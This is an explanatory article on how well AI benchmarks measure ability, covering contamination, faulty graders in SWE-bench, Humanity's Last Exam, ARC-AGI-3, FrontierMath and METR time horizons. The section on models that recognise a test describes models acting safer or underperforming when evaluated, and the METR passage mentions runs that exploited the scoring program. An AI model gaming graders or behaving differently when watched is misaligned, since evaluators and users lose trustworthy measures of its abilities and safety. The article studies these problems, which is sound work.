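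In a parallel test, researchers write new questions that resemble the old ones and compare the scores. This requires no access to the model's data or internals. In 2024, a team did this for GSM8K with a set called GSM1k. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) reports that accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new questions for models in the Phi and Mistral families.

The comparison only works if both sets of questions are equally hard, because harder questions would also lower the scores of models that had never seen the original test. *Excess Separability* therefore recommends that benchmark makers set aside a random part of the questions before release, so that the two parts differ only by chance. With 1,000 questions in each part and a score near 80%, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, so the comparison can detect score inflation of about 3.5 points or more. MMLU, MATH, ARC and HellaSwag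 have no questions set aside in this way.

Another check is to change the surface of a question but keep its structure, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with MATH. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) did the same with classic psychology experiments. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters seemed to reproduce the conformity effect, in which people go along with a group's answer. The effect was 46% with the familiar material and 4% with new material, which suggests the model was mostly repeating a well-known result.

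### How much contamination raises scores

The near-perfect MATH scores required an unrealistic amount of contamination. For the largest model, 100 copies of the test set made up about 2% of the training text. Up to ten copies had almost no effect on the score, but in almost all the models a single copy pushed the loss on the test solutions below the minimum that a scaling law predicted for clean data. Longer training on fresh text weakened the effect of the copies.

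Contamination late in training can raise scores a lot with fewer repetitions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six benchmarks. The fine-tuned model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. With 1.2 million clean examples the average was 61.2%, so a contaminated model can still score lower than one trained on much more clean data.

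### Why a private test set is not enough

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still train the model on many questions of the same kind. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons between models.

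"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" reports tests of 56 base models, which are pretrained but not instruction-tuned. At the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. Around that time, developers had started adding instructions and question-answer text to pretraining, or choosing training data according to benchmark results. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each test, which for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both tests.

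The newer models could also have gained that lead by memorising questions, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. The newer models had no clear advantage on the usual versions, which have no lettered options, but did much better when the same questions had lettered options, as in MMLU. They had apparently become better at answering questions in that format, and would have the same advantage on a private test that used it.

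Spiesberger and colleagues tested more directly whether keeping test questions secret protects a benchmark. They trained Olmo 3 on one half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, and used the other half as a private test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the training used exact copies or reworded versions. Accuracy did not rise on a related benchmark of detective stories, but Olmo scored close to chance there, so a small improvement would have been hard to see.

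In another experiment, only 4 in 10,000 training examples were reworded questions, which the researchers estimated to be the natural rate. Scores on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. However, the researchers had found no natural equivalents of MuSR questions in Olmo's data, so they had to generate them.

Developers can also choose pretraining data to match a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a program that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and selects the closest ones for training. Anyone who knows the format of a private test could write examples in that format and select training data the same way.

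*LLM Olympiad* proposes a sealed exam, in which developers submit a finished model before they see any tasks. As long as the tasks stay secret until then, no model can have trained on them. The exam would also stop developers from trying many versions and publishing only the best result, a problem on leaderboards based on users' votes. But models trained more on the exam's format would still have an advantage, unless the format was also new.

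Practice may also account for some reported gains in reasoning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) examines versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that other teams had trained further to reason, and whose published scores were on average 27 points above the original model's. Wang and Heckel gave all the models, including the original, a short round of reinforcement learning, first on one solved problem and then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer a model gave most often. Most of the gap disappeared. One exception was a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model.

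Wang and Heckel conclude that the original model could already reason about as well as most of the others but was unfamiliar with the task. But the extra round may have taught it something the others had learned earlier. A model's score after such preparation is more relevant to someone who plans to train it further, while the lower score is accurate for someone who will use it as it is.

### SWE-bench Verified

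The history of SWE-bench shows how a faulty grader and contamination can combine. The benchmark consists of problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a programmer had already written a fix and tests for it. A model receives the problem description and the code, but not the tests. Its fix must pass the tests without breaking anything that worked before. However, the programmers wrote the tests to check their own fixes, so a different fix can be correct and still fail.

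OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a coding problem whose description and tests don't match. The description says only that a setting has no effect, but the tests require a warning with exact wording that project members had agreed on elsewhere. To remove such problems, OpenAI worked with 93 software developers, who flagged 61.1% of the problems they reviewed for tests that might reject valid fixes and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the 500 problems in the final set, up from 16% on the original benchmark. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the increase did not come only from choosing easier ones.

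Many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that in the later audit of 138 hard problems, the tests for 35.5% of them required one particular implementation. One set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", which the description never names. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

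A model that remembers the original fix can pass such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem's description does not specify. The model's written reasoning included a detail from the project's release notes, that this setting had been added around version 4.1 of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem, over up to 15 turns, to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short piece of the problem's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code verbatim, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its fix from little more than the problem's ID. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have leaked them in its questions, but another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

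These examples show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimates that contamination affects the success rates of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8%, which would lower a score of 80% to about 71%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a harder benchmark, the figure was up to 55.9%. Overly strict tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so we can't tell from a score alone whether it overstates or understates a model's ability to fix code.

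SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, had similar problems, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). OpenAI's automated review found that 27.4% of the tasks were broken, and software engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so at least 7.7% of all tasks must have been both broken and passed, or at least 14.4% by the engineers' count. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

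### Models that recognise a test

A test can be misleading if a model behaves differently when it is tested, even if the questions are secret and the grader is perfect. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that this could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release. A model will look safer than it is if it avoids harmful actions only when a situation looks like a test, and less capable than it is if it performs below its ability on a test of dangerous skills.

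Testers can check whether a model's responses depend on signs that a prompt is a test by varying those signs. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* compared prompts that named a psychology experiment with prompts that did not, and some effects appeared only when the experiment was named. A similar comparison can show that a safety test's result depends on such signs. If the result stays the same, the model may still have detected a sign that the testers did not think to remove.

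### When an imperfect score is still useful

A score with any of these faults can still help in choosing between models. If contamination adds five points to every model's score, their order stays the same. But the order can change if the effect is uneven. For example, if contamination adds eight points to one model's score and nothing to the score of a model that is really five points better, the weaker model scores three points higher.

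Evidence from image recognition is somewhat encouraging. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) recounts that small changes to the test data could alter a model's score considerably, but models that ranked high on ImageNet, the standard benchmark, usually ranked high on other image tests too.

Zhang and colleagues found much less agreement among language benchmarks. They ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared every pair of rankings with Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, this is

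τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

On average, two benchmarks put 76% of the pairs of models in the same order, a rank correlation of 0.52. After the researchers fine-tuned each model on practice material for each benchmark, the average rose to 88% of pairs, a correlation of 0.76. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from unequal preparation.

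Some of the agreement was to be expected, because the largest models had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest and would do better on almost any test. No model had more than 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the leading models. Two benchmarks can also agree because they share a weakness, such as rewarding recall. Agreement with another benchmark is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with something people want from a model.

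*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) shows how researchers can test whether benchmark results predict a desired ranking of models. It uses existing results to learn a scoring rule that produces the ranking, then checks the rule on models that were not used to learn it. The desired ranking came from a program that predicts which answers people prefer, so a good match would not show that real users agree with it.

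The evidence needed to support a benchmark score depends on what the score is used to claim. If it is used to rank models, it may be enough that the models keep their order on new and reworded questions. Claiming that it measures reasoning takes more evidence. Scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other reasoning tests than with scores on memory tests, and the models' mistakes should come from faulty reasoning rather than from the format of the answer.

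If a benchmark score is used to predict how well a model will do in practice, the prediction has to be checked against results from actual use. A software company could give ten models a sample of its own past tasks, rank them by how often its engineers accept the results, and compare that ranking with the one from a coding benchmark. With only ten models, a rank correlation below about 0.65 could easily be due to chance. The company would also have to repeat the comparison with newer models, because developers may have trained those models for the benchmark.

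## How can a test leave room for models to improve?

When the best models get close to a perfect score on a benchmark, benchmark makers need tasks that those models still fail. They have tried difficult questions written by experts, unfamiliar games that people can solve, problems that nobody has solved, and questions that model developers have never seen.

### Questions that current models miss

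*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) has 2,500 expert-written questions on mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other subjects. A program tried each submitted question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Of about 70,000 attempts to write a question, 13,000 passed, and human reviewers narrowed these down to the final set. Each question has a short reference answer, so a model judge only has to decide whether a response matches it.

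The best score on the full set in early 2025 was 8.0%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Unlike the earlier model, Claude Fable 5.2 had tools, which may account for part of the rise.

The filter also exaggerates the rise. If a model can answer 80% of a pool of questions and the test keeps only the other 20%, the model scores 0 on the test. A later model that answers 95% of the pool, including everything the first one could, scores 75%. Someone who asks questions like those in the whole pool would see a 15-point improvement.

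Removing the questions that certain models answer correctly also puts those models at a disadvantage. If two models each know 30% of the answers in a pool, and what one knows is unrelated to what the other knows, removing every question the first gets right leaves it with a score of 0% and the second with 30%. Real models know many of the same things, so the effect is smaller, but it can still distort a ranking. A model that answers a question correctly half the time may also fail it during filtering and pass it in the test without having improved. Phan and colleagues warn that small gains near zero are therefore weak evidence of progress.

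Keeping only the questions that models fail also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and the models "failed" all of them, 2,100 of the 13,000 remaining questions, or 16%, would be faulty. Reviewers then have to find these faults in questions that few people can answer.

Some wrong reference answers remained. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the reference answers, and with 18–25% in health, biology and chemistry. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 multi-step physics questions and found 16 reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. Experts who disagree with a reference answer may themselves be mistaken. But if 15% of the reference answers are wrong and no model gives those wrong answers, a score of 74.2% leaves room for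 about 11 more points, not 26.

Some questions were also easier than they looked. According to Scale Labs, part of the company that built HLE with the Center for AI Safety, the makers used models with web search to find questions whose answers could be looked up, then removed them and replaced some from a reserve. The makers also seem to have become less ambitious. In 2025 they introduced HLE as the final academic benchmark of its kind, but the version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes it only as expert-level.

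The makers have since cleaned and revised the questions with help from researchers in each field. The result, HLE-Diamond, has 500 questions that test reasoning and 500 that test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it without tools when Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the test in October. Correcting the answer key raises the highest score a model can reach, but it doesn't make the questions that were already sound harder.

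A less distorting filter removes only the problems that every model can solve. For CritPt, a set of research problems in physics, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 of 70 problems that each of seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. This treats the seven models alike. If one of them solved 3.5 more problems than another on average, its lead grows from 5 percentage points on the full set to 8.75 on the remaining 40. The larger lead is no more significant, though, because all seven models scored the same on the dropped problems.

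### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI is a series of tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first version, from 2019, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The second version, from March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle in the first version and 300 seconds in the second.

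*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, gives a reason for abandoning this format. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. The Foundation believes that leading models have had such training, whether or not anyone intended it. In one test, Gemini 3's reasoning used the ARC puzzles' colour code, in which 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

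ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 simple video games that a small studio built for it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls ARC-AGI-3 the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action at a time: a key press, a click on a cell, or undo. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", so knowledge from training is of little use. The first level of each game serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

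A program detects when a player completes a level, so there is no answer key to get wrong. To make sure that luck isn't enough, the studio ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps. Ten members of the public then tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. So when the Foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people completed each one, though six or more completed many of them.

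The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people took. For a level on which the human baseline is h actions and the model takes a,

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

The baseline is close to the median of the people who completed the level, for instance the third best of five. A level that the model doesn't complete scores 0. (The Foundation's paper prints the 1.15 inside the square, but *VISTA* (2026) gives this version for the official scoring program, and it fits the paper's statement that a level can score up to 115%.) Later levels count for more: level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Here is an invented result for a game with six levels:

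| Level (and weight) | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.72 and the weights to 21, so the game score is 32%, although the model completed five of the six levels. The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of completed levels, here 15/21, or 71%. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

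Squaring the ratio penalizes trial and error. A model that completes everything with twice as many actions as people scores 25%. Restarting a level also counts as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes. However, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game count, so a model can calculate for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

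In March 2026, the four models on the official leaderboard scored between 0.10% and 0.50%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

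A score of 70% can reflect quite different weaknesses. A model gets that score if it completes every level with about 20% more actions than people take, or if it plays the first five levels of six-level games like a person and always fails the last. Only the results for each level show which weakness a model has.

The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores shows how much still depends on the setup. At launch, the standard setup was a short prompt and no tools, because the Foundation wanted to measure how a model handles a task nobody has prepared it for. With a scaffold from Duke University built for these games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but stayed at 0.0% on another.

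The Foundation takes the first result as proof that models can read the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* concludes the opposite, that perception rather than planning determines the scores. A person sees each screen as a picture, while a model that reads it as text gets 4,096 numbers. The Duke scaffold let the model use code to pick out what it needed from earlier screens, so its success does not show that the model could read them unaided. If reading the screens was a large part of the difficulty, the March scores understated how well models could explore and plan.

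Most of the games are secret. The Foundation uses 55 to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for a competition. *Schema* (2026) explains that neither set is available for general academic use, so researchers test their methods on the 25 public games. The Foundation never includes public-game scores on its official leaderboard, because these games are easier and a program that just replays human moves scores 100% on them.

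### Problems nobody has solved

A problem without a known solution has no answer that could leak into training data. The research group Epoch AI has built a benchmark of such problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board rates their significance on a scale that starts at "moderately interesting". Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that each problem must have resisted serious attempts to solve it, and that a computer must be able to check any proposed solution.

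One problem asks for a certain kind of curve with an associated point of prime order 31 or more. This means adding the point to itself that many times, under a special addition rule, gives zero. No such curve was known when Epoch listed the problem, but a program can check a proposed one by doing the addition.

Epoch AI sells access to these checking programs, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. On an ordinary benchmark, a developer with access to the grader could train a model to exploit it. Any answer that passes one of Epoch's programs is a real solution, unless the program has a bug. But OpenAI can check far more attempts than its competitors, which matters because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

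These problems are much better for showing that something is possible than for tracking progress. If a model fails all 20 problems it tries, its true success rate on problems of that kind could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A failure also doesn't show how close the model came. When a model does solve a problem, the solution can enter the training data of later models, so nobody can use the problem again in the same way. The remaining problems are probably harder, so even a steadily improving model might solve three in one month and none in the next six.

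Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced the benchmark, gives a different reason for it. AI systems had already solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it was hard to know how significant those problems were or how seriously people had tried to solve them. Epoch AI acknowledges that by July 2026 AI had made highly significant contributions on its own, for example to the question of how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The benchmark can add a list of problems chosen in advance. Without one, people hear about the problems a model solved but not the ones it failed to solve.

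Requiring solutions that a computer can check favours problems that ask for a specific object, such as a curve or a counterexample. It leaves out work whose main value is a new concept or a better explanation. Some mathematicians also object to using famous problems as benchmarks at all.

### Secret questions

Testers who want many questions and regular scores can write ordinary ones and keep them secret. Artificial Analysis has moved in this direction with its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, and gave more weight to private tests to prevent gaming. Version 5 followed in October, with 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are secret:

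| Test | Task | Items | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Parts of office projects that last several weeks | 91 | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Routine work across several business programs | 657 | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks on a command line | 66 | 10% | No |
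| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 70 | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics research problems | 40 | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not making up answers | 3,000 | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-written questions | 1,000 | 10% | No |

The best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 on the new version. Developers of open-weight models may have trained more heavily for the public tests, which would make the new gap more accurate. But the new tests also cover different work, and harder tests can widen a gap by themselves. To separate these explanations, Artificial Analysis would have to compare the same models on public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty.

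Private tests are seldom completely secret, because testing a commercial model requires sending the questions to the developer's computers. This is why the ARC Prize Foundation calls the games it uses for this "semi-private". Training on similar questions can also raise scores on a private test, as it did with MuSR. There is little evidence on whether keeping a test private delays saturation.

Test makers can also replace questions as models learn to answer them. For the latest version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis dropped saturated questions and the 600 it had published, corrected others and wrote new ones. The total fell from 6,000 to 3,000. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, so comparing new models with older ones requires running the older ones again. HLE also has a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling.

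The main drawback of keeping questions private is that outsiders can't look for mistakes. Researchers could find the 16 faulty physics answers in HLE and the wrong keys in MMLU because those questions were public. No outsider can check the 40 private CritPt problems. If two of their answer keys were wrong, a model that had solved both problems would lose 5 points on CritPt and half a point on the Index. The two leading models on the Index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were one point apart.

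Partial secrecy can be worse than none if it favours one developer, because a public test gives every developer the same opportunity to cheat. According to Our World in Data, OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, and has exclusive access to part of it.

Most of these problems have partial remedies. Testers could let independent experts inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and publish each set after retiring it. Outsiders could then check old scores, though too late to correct decisions already based on them.

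### How long the tests stayed informative

| Test | Early best score | Best score in November 2026 | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools | about 22 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% | 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 0.5% (March 2026) | 79% | 8 months |

(The ARC-AGI-2 scores are for OpenAI's o3, from *ARC-AGI-2* by Chollet and colleagues, and for GPT-6.2 Astra, from the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes.)

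ARC-AGI-3 was the newest design and lost its room for improvement fastest. This doesn't necessarily make games a worse format than exam questions, because the tests were released at different times. A benchmark released in 2026 was used to test stronger models that were improving faster than those available a year earlier.

The time between the two scores also overstates how long a test was useful, since a test distinguishes between models as poorly near zero as it does near 100%. In a six-level game, completing the tutorial level as efficiently as a person earns 1/21 of the game's score. In a test of 55 games, that one level adds 0.09 percentage points to the total. The best score in March, 0.50%, equals about six tutorial levels, and the lowest, 0.10%, equals about one. These scores show that all the models were far behind people, but give little evidence of which model was better.

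A test with both easy and hard items can distinguish between current models and still leave room for improvement. Humanity's Last Exam deliberately excluded easy items, so models scored very low at first and the test could barely distinguish between them. Open problems could stay hard the longest, since Epoch can keep adding new ones, but they provide the fewest measurements.

### Hard tests that measure little

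A test that asked models to predict 20 coin tosses would never become saturated, and it would measure nothing. Difficulty leaves room for higher scores, but someone still has to show that the higher scores matter. In the words of Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." (Hill-climbing here means making a score go up.)

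Phan and colleagues write that a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research independently. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), which introduces a benchmark with questions based on research papers, supports their caution. It finds that models that reason well about science are not reliably good at forecasting it. Both abilities are hard to acquire, and a researcher needs both to choose which experiment to run.

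For years, language models did badly on the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, even as they grew larger and did better on other benchmarks. Then OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, made rapid progress. The Foundation regards this as the first clear sign of an ability that later made coding agents useful. That is some evidence that the puzzles measured more than skill at puzzles, but it is one case, and the Foundation described it afterwards. A better test would be to predict now which practical tasks models will become good at as their ARC-AGI-3 scores rise, and then check.

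FrontierCode takes a more direct approach and tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's change. If models eventually pass 95% of its tasks, it will not be much use for ranking them, but maintainers could still use it to estimate how often they would have to reject a model's work.

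## How can ability on long tasks be measured?

A benchmark score of 70% gives little idea of how large a job a model could take over, because the score has no unit. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, instead measures models' ability in human working time. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

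*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, a scale meant to compare models as different as GPT-2 and OpenAI's o1 and to outlast any single benchmark. The scale is based on how long people take to complete tasks, which has no upper limit, so testers can keep adding longer tasks as long as they can find people to do them.

### Timing people

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 take people between 1 and 30 seconds, and their main purpose is to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 range from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research tasks take about eight hours each. Some examples:

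| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Write graphics-chip code that makes a financial testing tool 30 times faster |

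A program scores every task. Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that models failed, which can exaggerate later progress. Kwa and colleagues did not filter their tasks this way.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. These professionals average about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The first version used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

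METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully. If three people finish in 1, 3 and 9 hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 3 × 9, or 3 hours, while the ordinary average is 4.3 hours. The geometric mean suits working times because they tend to differ between people by a factor rather than by a fixed number of minutes. When too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from its own quality checks.

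### Fitting the curve

METR now runs each model six times on every task, with a scaffold and a limit on tokens and time. Staff look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task, and rescore them. Every run then counts as a success or a failure. METR gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, so that the group does not dominate the result.

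The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits this decline with a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the decline. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of task length changes the bracket by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

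For a model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.7, the curve gives:

| Human time | 15 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h | 32 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 94% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% |

At the 80% horizon, σ(x) = 0.8, so x = log 4 = 1.386. Dividing by the β of 0.7 gives 1.98 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 4 / 2^1.98 hours, or about one hour. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons about one-fifth as long as 50% ones, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

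By the same calculation, the 99% horizon of this model is two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report that figure because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A buyer who needs near-perfect reliability can therefore expect it only on tasks far shorter than the published horizon.

### How to read a time horizon

The four hours in a four-hour horizon are the time a person needs for the task, not the time a model can work unattended. When a model completes a task, it is usually several times faster than a person.

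A model with a four-hour horizon may consistently solve some four-hour tasks and consistently fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs ended in all successes or all failures. If each run had succeeded independently with the probability given by the fitted curve, about 60% would have done so. Repeating the same tasks therefore adds little information, and a more precise estimate of the horizon requires more tasks.

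METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The human times are those of capable outsiders, such as a new employee or a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A task that takes a contractor four hours might take a maintainer 13 to 48 minutes. The same model would therefore have a much shorter horizon if METR timed maintainers.

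Horizons also differ between fields. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but with horizons at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. The phrase "the time horizon" of a model refers to its horizon on METR's software tasks.

### From 50 minutes to a working week

The first version, in March 2025, covered 13 models released since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months. To get the doubling time, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. If the base-2 logarithm rises by b per month, the horizon doubles every 1/b months.

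Time Horizon 1.1 followed in January 2026. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports new estimates for 14 of the 33 earlier models, and most fall within the old confidence intervals. The two versions share 155 tasks, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes, so this agreement is weaker confirmation of the old estimates than agreement on entirely separate tasks would be.

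The new version was nearly saturated within weeks. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, though she still doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

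The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks a model fails, as well as tasks it solves, to estimate its time horizon. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left little to limit the estimate from above, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." The interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

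Small choices in the analysis also began to matter. In March METR corrected a mistake in a setting that restrains the fitted curves, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Estimates for earlier models changed less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

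On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are estimated to take people much longer, and some are more open-ended, including tests of judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

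| Version | Tasks | Horizon of a leading model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 50 minutes | about 7 months |
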